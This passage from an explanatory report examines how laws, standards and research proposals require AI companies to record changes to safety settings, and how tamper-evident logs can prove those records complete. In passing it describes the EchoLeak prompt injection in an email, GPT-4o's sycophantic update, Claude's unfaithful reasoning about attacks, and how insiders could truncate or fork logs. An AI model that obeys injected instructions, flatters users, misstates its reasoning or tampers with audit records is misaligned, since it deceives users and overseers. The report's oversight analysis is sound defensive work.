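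The wording of Article 12 supports a narrower view. It calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which suggests that a simple system needs only simple logs. The drafters required the names of people for biometric identification but left them out of the general rule, so they probably meant to give other providers a choice. Other parts of the Act deal with design decisions and company procedures, so Article 12 doesn't need to cover them.

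The narrower view seems to be the better reading of the law, though the paper more accurately describes what an investigator would need. Its proposed fields would still need some adapting for safety settings. In the emergency service, the "final decision" would most naturally mean the decision about a particular call, not the earlier decision to raise the threshold for all calls.

Technical standards may settle some of this. The main ones for logging are EN 18229-1, a European standard, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard it refers to. Both were still drafts in December 2025, when the German engineering association VDE described them in its *EU AI Act* (2025). In July 2026, the EU still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

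According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and intervention by users or operators. An employee raising a threshold could count as operator intervention. But the log contents VDE lists mostly concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations and recovery attempts, along with timestamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft also calls for links between log entries and the system's design decisions and governance controls, which could let an investigator trace a new threshold to its approval. It does not set a fixed format, so two companies could follow it and keep quite different records of the same change.

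### Where a reason might appear

The provider of a high-risk system must also write technical documentation that shows how the system complies, and must keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to state the system's purpose, its version, and how that version relates to earlier ones. It must also include the main design choices and the reasons for them, changes planned in advance, signed and dated test reports, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

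The emergency service's new threshold affects which callers get help first, so it would surely be a relevant change, and the provider would have to describe it. It is less clear whether the provider would also have to justify the change, because the annex requires a rationale for design choices but only a description of later changes. A cautious provider would treat the new threshold as a design choice and explain it, but another might write only "threshold raised to 0.70" and consider the duty met.

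Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guides to these duties. Its *Technical documentation guideline* has a section called "Tracking of Changes Made", and its *Records guide* covers logs. AESIA describes its advice on logs as non-binding and provisional until the European standards are ready.

A provider must also run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for meeting the Act's requirements, including procedures for managing modifications and keeping records. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes prEN 18286, a draft standard for this duty. Once the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

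The Act leaves most of the detail of these procedures to the provider. An auditor can look for whatever the emergency service's own rules require, whether that is a manager's approval and reason for each new threshold or only a ticket. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies may simplify parts of their quality system. That is reasonable for a firm of ten people, but callers face the same risk when a small firm runs the emergency service.

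### Settings that belong to another company

Donoher, the Azure customer whose filter changed without notice, had no record of what Microsoft had done. If his product had been high-risk, the AI Act would have given him some leverage. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or component in it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

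This doesn't guarantee a changelog, because the two companies decide what information is necessary, and a small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on their analysis, argue that providers who build on other companies' models can struggle to get the technical information they need before and after launch. They examine one kind of system in depth, so their paper can't show how common the problem is.

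Under the Act, a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital using the stroke software, becomes its provider if it makes a substantial modification. It then takes on the documentation duties, and the original provider must supply the technical documentation and explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing. A deployer that makes a smaller change does not take on the documentation duties, and the change may appear only in the logs.

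### After a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

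It must inform the authorities before altering the system during this investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If a caller died after scoring 0.62, the emergency service could not put the threshold back to 0.50 and rerun the call without informing them first. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance repeats this restriction. An urgent fix to protect other callers would probably need the same notice, because the Act treats corrective action as part of the investigation.

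Article 73 requires the provider to notify the authorities but not to get their permission, and it doesn't explicitly require the provider to save a copy of the old configuration. A company could notify the authorities, overwrite the setting a minute later and still comply with the article's wording, although it might breach its duty to cooperate with them. OpenAI did save a copy in July 2026, when it preserved the storage of its compromised package store before replacing the store.

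Article 73 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules defining those systems don't take effect until December 2027, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before then.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, gained new powers in July 2026 that could matter more to investigators. It may order a company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance with the Act. During an inspection, its officials may copy records, question staff and record their answers. These powers cover AI systems made by the same company or group as their underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. Grok on X would fall into the second category, so after an episode like that of July 2025 the Office could order xAI to preserve its record of the live prompt if that record was needed to check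 compliance. The invented chatbot would remain under a national authority because it runs on another firm's model.

An order to retain records comes after someone has noticed a problem, so it can protect only the records that still exist. The EU's code for advanced models requires documentation in advance because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

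### The Code of Practice for the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. The drafters expected that part to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed it.

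A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks and a Model Report for each model, which it sends to the AI Office. The report must contain the system prompt, a description of all safety mitigations, and a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable. It must also set out the conditions under which that justification would fail and how the signatory decided to go ahead. Whenever the signatory updates either document, it must add a changelog that describes "how and why" the document changed, with a version number and a date.

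The chatbot company would not be covered, since the chapter applies to providers of models. The provider of the underlying model might be covered if it changed one of its own filters. It would have to update its report if the change materially undermined the case for the model's safety. If this was a deliberate change to the model, the provider would have to finish the update before releasing the change. Under the Code, a model with different safeguards is a different version, so at least some filter changes should count as changes to the model.

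The Code would probably still not cover a change to a self-harm filter. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider other risks, including risks to public mental health, but only those specific to the most capable models count as systemic. If the provider raised the threshold of a filter for bioweapons questions from 0.50 to 0.70, and this materially weakened its safety case, the Code would require a record of the change and the reason for it. This is the clearest requirement to explain a loosened safeguard among the AI rules considered here.

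What must be recorded depends on the provider's own view of what is material. The Code also covers reports rather than live settings. Providers must generally update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, so it could easily miss a short-lived change like the one in May 2025, when someone edited Grok's system prompt and it was restored the next day.

Another measure requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. This might cover decisions to carry on, and the advice to let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June 2026 could reasonably count as one. But signatories need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. The records could therefore be scattered across emails and tickets, as Ojewale and colleagues describe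 at AI deployers, and staff might explain a decision only after they know how it turned out.

The Code has stronger requirements once something has gone wrong. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must eventually supply the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If it lacks any of this information when it reports, it must record that, so the AI Office would learn early which records were missing. An annual assessment of the company's framework must also list each departure from it and the reason. This list is a little like a register of waivers, although the company may write the entries months after the departures.

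### How long companies must keep the records

The EU rules set very different minimum periods for different records:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, for the logs they control | Six months |
| Technical documentation and quality-system documents | Provider | Ten years from when the system goes on the market |
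| Incident documentation under the Code | Signatory | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards under the Code | Signatory | Ten years from when the model goes on the market |
| "Key decisions" under the Code | Signatory | None stated |

appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and other laws, including data-protection law, can change the period. Six months would be too short for some accidents. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five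 years after an infringement ends, which could be long after the logs were deleted.

How long a company must keep its record of a new threshold therefore depends on where it records the change. The company may be able to delete the record after six months if the change appears only in the automatic logs, but the ten-year period applies if it also appears in the technical documentation.

The ten-year retention period in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* starts when the system goes on the market, even for documentation of later changes. If the emergency service launched in January 2028 and its provider loosened the threshold in November 2037, the provider would have to keep the documentation for only about two more months. The SEC's rule for descriptions of risk controls would avoid this because its retention period starts when a control is no longer used.

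### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

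SB 53 thus requires developers to publish their reason for changing a framework. Anyone with a copy of the old framework can compare it with the new one and judge whether the justification makes sense. Developers may remove sensitive information such as trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the full changelog goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

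The law would not have applied to the chatbot's threshold, because the company doesn't develop frontier models. A self-harm filter is also unlikely to appear in a framework about catastrophic risk. Even a frontier developer could loosen a filter without changing its framework if the document promised only "appropriate safeguards". Developers have a reason to write in general terms, because they have to explain more changes if their published framework is more specific.

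New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach. It also centres on the large developer's published framework, so the same conclusion about the threshold applies.

Members of Congress have proposed three federal laws to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December 2026, so none yet requires companies to record anything.

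## What should a record of a safety change contain?

Under most of the laws described so far, the chatbot company could record only "threshold raised to 0.70" and a date. Readers would learn that the filter had become looser, but not whether the change was reasonable. Several published proposals describe more detailed records. None is binding, and those that deal mainly with new model versions need adapting for a filter threshold.

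### One ledger for software and people

Ojewale and colleagues propose a single ledger that holds both the entries that software makes automatically and the approvals and waivers that people write. People can also add attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each decision entry lists any constraints and points to supporting documents, such as a risk assessment.

Every entry in the ledger has the same core fields: an entry number, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each entry also has a free-form space for details, and codes that link it to the previous entry and make later alterations detectable. The identifiers make the ledger useful because a search for one deployment should bring up a threshold change, its approval and every later filter block, in order.

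The framework also treats prompts and safety policies as versioned assets. Each edit creates a new version that records who made it and when, and the earlier text stays available. An investigator can then read the exact prompt from the day of an accident instead of relying on an engineer's memory.

The core fields do not include an old value, a new value, an expiry date or a rollback plan. Teams would record these in the free-form details, where one might write "0.50 to 0.70" and another "loosened slightly". Ojewale and colleagues expect each sector to add a "profile" of extra compulsory fields, and safety settings would need one. A profile looks easy to build, because their open-source demonstration includes a tool that prompts staff for a decision's owner, rationale and scope, and a short configuration file sets which fields are compulsory. The demonstration is evidence that the software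 can be built, but they haven't tested the ledger in a working organisation, so it doesn't show whether investigators reach better answers with it.

### What investigators would add

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three types of possible causes of an accident: faults in the system (its training, system prompt or surrounding software), faults in its circumstances (an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page), and errors by the agent itself, such as overlooking an important input. To decide between these explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

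Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but public accounts don't explain why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues would want the change logs for Copilot's defences, including the log for the fix. The fix is also a safety change, and outsiders need to know what it altered to judge whether it dealt with the cause.

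Their framework adds that the record should identify the exact model version and run-time settings, because investigators may need to rerun the system as it was. Each component should also have its own log, so that the filter's score is recorded separately from the chatbot's reply. However, they ask for a change log "for each new model version", which is too infrequent for settings, because a company might change a threshold ten times between two versions.

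AI agents need fuller activity logs because they take long sequences of actions. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and check an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. The log should therefore include the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the results, and, where available, the plans it considered and dropped. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep their records in one sequence.

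Punzi and colleagues give the most detailed list of fields in their guiding questions for the EU AI Act, which cover how a provider logs a substantial modification. The fields are who initiated the change, who approved it, when it became active, the reason for it, the affected components, the system's state before and after, and the results of any tests the provider ran afterwards. The questions are suggestions for compliance teams and go further than the wording of the Act. They cover only substantial modifications, but all the fields would also suit a record of a change to a threshold.

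### The record for the threshold change

Here is a full record for the chatbot company's change. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Self-harm filter: score at which a crisis-line message replaces the normal reply |
| Old value | 0.50 |
| New value | 0.70 |
| Scope | Text chats by adult users, about 1,000,000 messages a day; accounts of under-18s stay at 0.50 |
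| Start | 3 March 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 31 March 2026, 10:00 UTC; returns to 0.50 unless someone approves an extension |
| Made by | Deployment program, version 8.3, at the request of a named engineer |
| Approver | Named head of user safety, 2 March 2026, 16:20 UTC |
| Reason | Frequent false alarms on song lyrics, crime novels and nursing coursework |
| Evidence | Test on 400 messages that showed real risk and 50,000 that did not; missed cases rise from 5% to 12%, false alarms fall from 1% to 0.4% |
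| Rollback plan | On-call engineer may restore 0.50 at any time, and must do so if weekly checks suggest more than 200 extra missed cases a day |
| Versions | Identifiers of the chatbot model, the filter and the system prompt |

The company's written policy sets 0.50 as the normal threshold, so this approval is also a waiver and has an end date.

The company estimates that 2,000 of the million daily messages show real risk, which leaves 998,000 that do not. Applying the test results to those figures gives the expected effect:

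| Messages per day | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk, filter misses it | 100 | 240 |
| Real risk, filter catches it | 1,900 | 1,760 |
| No real risk, false alarm | 9,980 | 3,992 |
| All crisis-line replies | 11,880 | 5,752 |

The new threshold spares users 5,988 false alarms a day but misses 140 more messages that show real risk, or about 43 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The percentages alone would give a different impression, because the miss rate rises by 7 percentage points while the false alarm rate falls by only 0.6. Readers need the daily counts as well, since harmless messages are much more common than risky ones.

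Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. A false alarm annoys a nursing student, while a miss could leave someone in danger without a crisis line number. Over the 28 days of the waiver, the company would accept about 3,920 extra misses. A regulator might well conclude that this was too many, and the head of user safety would have to defend approving the waiver when she knew those figures.

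The record also lets a reader challenge the numbers. The miss rate of 12 per cent comes from 48 misses among 400 test messages. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 16 per cent, or roughly 180 to 310 misses a day. The figure of 2,000 at-risk messages is also an estimate, and if the true number is 4,000, the extra misses double to 280 a day. A reader might also ask why the company didn't try 0.60 first, or find another way to handle coursework. If the approver considered such alternatives, they belong in the reason field.

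After the change, staff can check the forecast by reading a sample of the messages that score at least 0.50 but below 0.70, since the filter now treats only these differently. Based on the company's figures, there should be 6,128 such messages a day, and about one in 44 should show real risk. If the proportion in the sample is much higher, the basis for the approval was wrong and the rollback plan applies.

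Some commercial products already record some of this information. CrowdStrike's *Policy Audit Log* describes a log of changes to the rules that a security product applies to AI systems. Each entry has the time, the user, the action, the affected policy, a short message, and the complete old and new settings. Including the old settings is an advantage over the request that AWS logs when a customer changes a guardrail, which omits them. But CrowdStrike lists no field for an approver, a reason, evidence or an expiry date. In the sample entry, someone has switched on a detector for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input), and the message only repeats who updated which policy.

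### Three questions the record should answer

One way to test a set of records is to try to answer specific questions from them.

To find which threshold was in force at 14:05 on 17 March, an investigator looks for the latest change before that time and checks its scope, expiry and any rollback. The threshold was 0.70 for an adult user and 0.50 for a 15-year-old. Without the scope field, the investigator might report the wrong threshold for the 15-year-old.

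The answer could still be wrong if the change didn't reach every server, as at Knight Capital. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for managing the identities of AI systems, recommends putting the model version and deployment configuration in every audit log entry. If the filter saved each score with the threshold it applied, the investigator could look up the threshold used for the message. A mismatch between the activity log and the change record would also reveal any server still using the old value.

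**Which waivers had expired but were still active?** Suppose the waiver ended on 31 March, but the filter is still set to 0.70 on 2 April. Since the waiver ended, the company has missed about 140 extra messages a day without anyone's permission. A program can find this by comparing each waiver's expiry date with the live setting, but only if the expiry is a date rather than a condition such as "until the new classifier is ready". The framework of Ojewale and colleagues allows waivers limited only by scope, so the company would need to add a review date to those. Automatic expiry would be safer, but the company should also log the return to 0.50 as a change.

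The record should show which changes had no approval. An attached approval counts only if it came before the change and covers the same setting, value and scope. For example, permission to try a value of 0.60 wouldn't cover a move to 0.70.

A missing record of approval can also mislead, because the approval may have been given and its record lost. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's written policy covers emails with attachments and requires a permission from a separate authorisation server. For one such email, the server's complete log contains no matching permission, so the firm's claim is false. For another, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so Zhao classes the email as undecidable and has the auditor name the missing record.

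*Auditable Agents* (2026) holds that an assessment is undecidable if a required field is missing, however much else is on file. The chatbot company should therefore report its results in three groups: changes with a valid approval, changes without one, and changes whose records are too incomplete to tell. Without the third group, a company with poor records could look better than one with good records.

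### When users have different settings

Companies often release a change to a small share of users first. This is sensible, but it means that the threshold at 14:05 can differ between users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints in March and April 2026 about worse results from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of its answers. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

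These changes affected the quality of coding help, not safety, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the delay to poor records. But someone investigating a safety failure could face the same confusion. For a staged release, the change record should give each stage's start time and share of users, and the rule that assigns users to groups. Each conversation's log should also identify the configuration that applied.

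Totals can hide a problem in the early stages. If 10 per cent of the chatbot's users move to 0.70 and their messages are typical, expected misses across the service rise only from 100 to 114 a day. A manager watching the total could easily mistake that for ordinary variation, even though the filter misses more than twice as many at-risk messages among those users as before.

### Emergency changes

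At 02:10 one night, the filter malfunctions and sends the crisis-line message to every user. The on-call engineer switches it off, because waiting for the head of user safety to wake up would be unreasonable. While the filter is off, about 83 at-risk messages an hour get no crisis-line reply, assuming they arrive evenly through the day.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) covers how EU financial companies manage risks to their computer systems. It requires them to have procedures to document, reassess and approve emergency changes after staff have made them, as set out in Advisera's *Article 17*. They must also plan in advance how to abort or recover from a change that fails.

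For the chatbot, the engineer could write a two-line entry when she makes the change, saying what she switched off and why it couldn't wait. The software would add the time and a short expiry, perhaps 12 hours. The approver would review the change in the morning, and the entry for that review must show when it actually took place. If the company backdated it, an auditor could no longer tell an emergency from an ordinary change with prior approval.

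The approver also needs a way to record that the change was a mistake, because a review that can only end in approval is a formality. The company should count its emergency changes, because staff who find normal approval slow may start to call routine changes urgent.

### A supplier's silent update

Donoher, whose Azure filter changed without notice, couldn't have recorded an update he didn't know about, but a deployer can test for such updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. The deployer sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely choices. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so a statistical test checks whether their averages have shifted. Sending one request an hour to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost about $0.14 a year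 at the prices charged then.

They monitored 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two did not respond. No provider confirmed a particular change, so 37 is an estimate. It may include hardware or software changes that have little to do with safety, because the method detects a difference but not its cause.

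The method needs a service that returns probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an alternative that needs only the model's ordinary output and costs about one-thirtieth as much as comparable methods. Its developers demonstrated it on 131 services.

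Neither method would necessarily have helped Donoher, because a content filter is separate from the model and can change while the model stays the same. A deployer could test the filter by sending it the same set of messages every day and saving the scores. If a message that scored 0.62 on Monday scores 0.48 on Tuesday, the deployer should create a change record that lists the maker of the change as "supplier, unconfirmed" and gives the times of the two tests as its earliest and latest possible start. The deployer should also record what it decided to do, since the message now falls below its threshold of 0.50 and gets through.

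### Changes made by an AI agent

An AI agent might adjust a filter, for example after someone asks it to reduce false alarms. If it uses an engineer's account, the log will show the change under the engineer's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that no one can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in any later log. The agent therefore needs its own identity, and the record should include that identity, the agent's version, the instruction it was following and who gave that instruction. *Who Governs the Machine?* would assign every AI identity an accountable human owner.

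An approval that appears only in the agent's own log is weak evidence. In Zhao's example, the agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from the authorisation server for that recipient and attachment, so the confirmation doesn't count. Likewise, the chatbot company should keep approvals in a system that the agent can't write to, and each approval should name the setting and the permitted value.

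When an agent makes a safety change, the reason field should contain the reason of the person who approved the change or set the agent's limits. The record can include the agent's own explanation as part of its output, but that explanation may be unreliable. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude's written reasoning was a biased guide to why it had attacked real systems.

Agents that can rewrite their own instructions are harder to handle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that after an agent edits its system prompt or installs a new tool, the earlier approval no longer describes the agent that is running. One possible remedy is to tie the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them until someone authorises the agent again. This would give the company a clear point at which to make a record.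 However, the agent's memory might change with every task, and these cancellations could interrupt it constantly. The company would probably have to leave some items out of the fingerprint.

### Every change, or only the material ones?

There is a good case for logging every change. According to a recital to the EU's rules for financial companies, on the legal site Springlex (2024), changes "regardless of their scale, carry inherent risks". Few engineers, for example, would have considered the new line in Claude Code's system prompt material when it was added. It set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, and weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop.

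Small changes can also cause problems in combination. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI update from April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. If a company logs only the changes that look important at the time, its investigators might not have a full list of the changes to examine.

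The main argument for logging less is that staff have limited attention. Ojewale and colleagues write that the goal "is not to preserve every low-level knob", but to keep enough to understand how the system behaved and whether a change might explain a difference in results. They warn that a busy system can generate millions of records. Staff who have to justify each one will soon start pasting in the same justification.

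The two sides are partly talking about different records. Automatic change records take almost no effort, so a company should keep one for every change to a safety setting. Reasons, evidence and approvals take up people's time, so it makes sense to require them individually only for material changes. Anthropic goes further for Claude Code's system prompt and now runs a broad set of tests on every change to it. That seems justified for a prompt, where it is hard to predict a line's effect by reading it.

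The company still has to define "material", and rules for chemical plants show one way to do it. Washington State Legislature's *Management of change* requires employers to consider, before making a change, its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. It exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. In a letter about the equivalent federal rule, OSHA (2006), the US workplace safety regulator, confirmed that the rule doesn't require employers to keep a file proving that a replacement was in kind. An inspector could check the up-to-date equipment information that another rule requires, but there may be no record of the judgement itself.

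This exemption would be risky for AI settings. A new version of a company's filter may give the same messages lower scores than the old version did. If the company installs it and leaves the threshold at 0.70, the safeguard would then be weaker, even though the change looks like a replacement in kind.

A definition based on the size of the change has a similar weakness, since a change of 0.05 may matter a lot on one filter and very little on another. Measuring the effect would be better. The chatbot company could treat a change as material if its standard test predicts more than 10 extra misses a day compared with the last approved setting. The test has to be broad enough, though, and the one Anthropic first used for its new prompt line was too narrow. Punzi and colleagues instead suggest approved ranges, like those in the FDA's change control plans, with data on file to prove that each change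 stayed within them.

A combination of criteria would probably work best for most companies. A change would be material if it switches off a filter, a monitor or a log, gives an agent new access, goes outside an approved range, or fails the test of effect. Changes with an uncertain effect, including most edits to a system prompt and new versions of a filter, would count as material until someone has tested them. Everything else would go into the automatic log labeled "minor", with the name of the person or rule that applied the label. An auditor could pick a few minor changes at random and rerun the safety test on them.

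## How can anyone tell that the record is complete and true?

Suppose the chatbot company gives an investigator its record of the threshold change, with every field filled in. The investigator should still ask whether anyone altered an entry after writing it, whether any entries are missing, and whether the log matches the system that was running. These problems need different remedies, because a log that nobody has altered may still omit the change that mattered, or list a threshold of 0.50 for a filter that was running at 0.70.

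### Has anyone altered an entry?

Software can detect alterations with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte codes. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single digit gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, so the code works as a fingerprint of the text.

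A hash chain extends this to a whole log by making each code depend on the one before it. If H is the hash function and r(i) is entry number i, the software stores this code with the entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead. Here is a chain of three entries for the chatbot's filter, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

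| i | Entry r(i) | Code h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February: threshold set to 0.50 | H(start, r(1)) = 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March: threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.70 | H(7c1e, r(2)) = b204 |
| 3 | 31 March: threshold returned from 0.70 to 0.50 | H(b204, r(3)) = 59fa |

If an employee later edits entry 2 so that the threshold appears to have risen only to 0.60, the entry no longer produces the code b204, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. If the employee also replaced b204 with the correct code for the edited text, the mismatch would move to entry 3, whose code depends on b204.

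But an employee who controls the whole log can recompute that code as well. The chain will still be valid but will no longer end in 59fa, and the auditor will notice only if somebody else has kept a copy of 59fa. Deleting entries 2 and 3 from the end of the log is even easier. Entry 1 is still a valid chain by itself, and it shows a threshold of 0.50 with no later changes.

Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail, but replaying it cannot reveal truncation unless the auditor has some evidence from outside the log. Their demonstration software recomputes the codes in a file, then reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. If the last two entries were missing, it would report no mismatch, only a smaller count, and the auditor would need to know what the count should have been.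 Replaying the chain also fails to detect alterations by someone who recomputes the later codes, which takes no secret key. The paper mentions stronger protections, such as digital signatures and outside timestamping services, as optional additions.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test that shows the same weakness. The researchers edited or deleted an entry at ten different positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent. A plain hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which has no entry after it. They also made ten "forks", alternative versions of the log with consistent codes throughout, as a careful forger would make them. The chain exposed none of the forks. Comparing the forks with fingerprints of the original log, which the researchers had placed on a public blockchain earlier, exposed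 all ten.

The chatbot company could get much of this protection by sending its latest code to an outside auditor after every change. If the auditor received 59fa on 31 March, neither a rewritten log nor a shortened one would match it. The auditor's copies would also expose some backdating. If the head of user safety wrote her approval on 5 March but dated it 2 March, the code the auditor received on 3 March would not cover it.

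The auditor can hold the hash without seeing the entries. However, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that a hash doesn't keep easily guessed information secret. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so someone who knew the rest of the entry could try them all. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

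### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain is slow to check because the auditor has to work through every entry between the one in question and the latest code. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their prototype used 3 KB for the same proof.

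The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code is left, called the root. In a log of eight entries, the company can prove that entry 3 is present by supplying three codes: the code of entry 4, the joint code of entries 1 and 2, and the joint code of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with entry 3 to compute the root and compares the result with the root already on file.

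Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 codes, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, that comes to 640 bytes. The company could therefore prove to a regulator that its log contained a particular approval without handing over the other 999,999 entries.

The tree also allows a compact proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. An auditor who has kept yesterday's root can demand this proof, and a company that has rewritten or cut its log can't produce it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses the same kind of tree. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time. If the certificate never appears, the submitter can use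 the promise as evidence against the operator.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the company running the log may be dishonest and that at least one auditor is honest. They stress that tampering can't be detected unless someone examines the log. A dishonest company could also show one version of its log to its auditor and another to the regulator, both valid. The auditor and the regulator would discover this only by comparing roots, so they need a way to exchange them, or the company has to publish each root where everyone can see it.

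### Who should hold the fingerprints?

The right way to protect a record depends on who might later dispute it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The researchers see a case for a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust, for example when one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's agent and harm results.

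The estimated cost of anchoring depends on the network. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, roughly the latest 100 seconds of the log would be unprotected at any moment. A company that changes its safety settings a few times a week could email each new code to its auditor, which seems sufficient when everyone accepts the auditor as neutral.

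Cloud companies can also act as witnesses. Amazon's CloudTrail produces chained fingerprints of its log files, so a customer can show that a file is unchanged. This works well in a dispute between the chatbot company and a user, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it relies on trusting Amazon, so it would be weaker evidence in a dispute with Amazon.

Write-once storage, which brokers may still choose under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, protects a log by blocking attempts to overwrite or delete its entries. Some products enforce this only through software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full administrator rights and physical access may be able to get around it. The chatbot company would be safer with storage that another organisation administers. It should still send out its codes, because an auditor can't tell from the storage alone whether the company has shown its whole archive.

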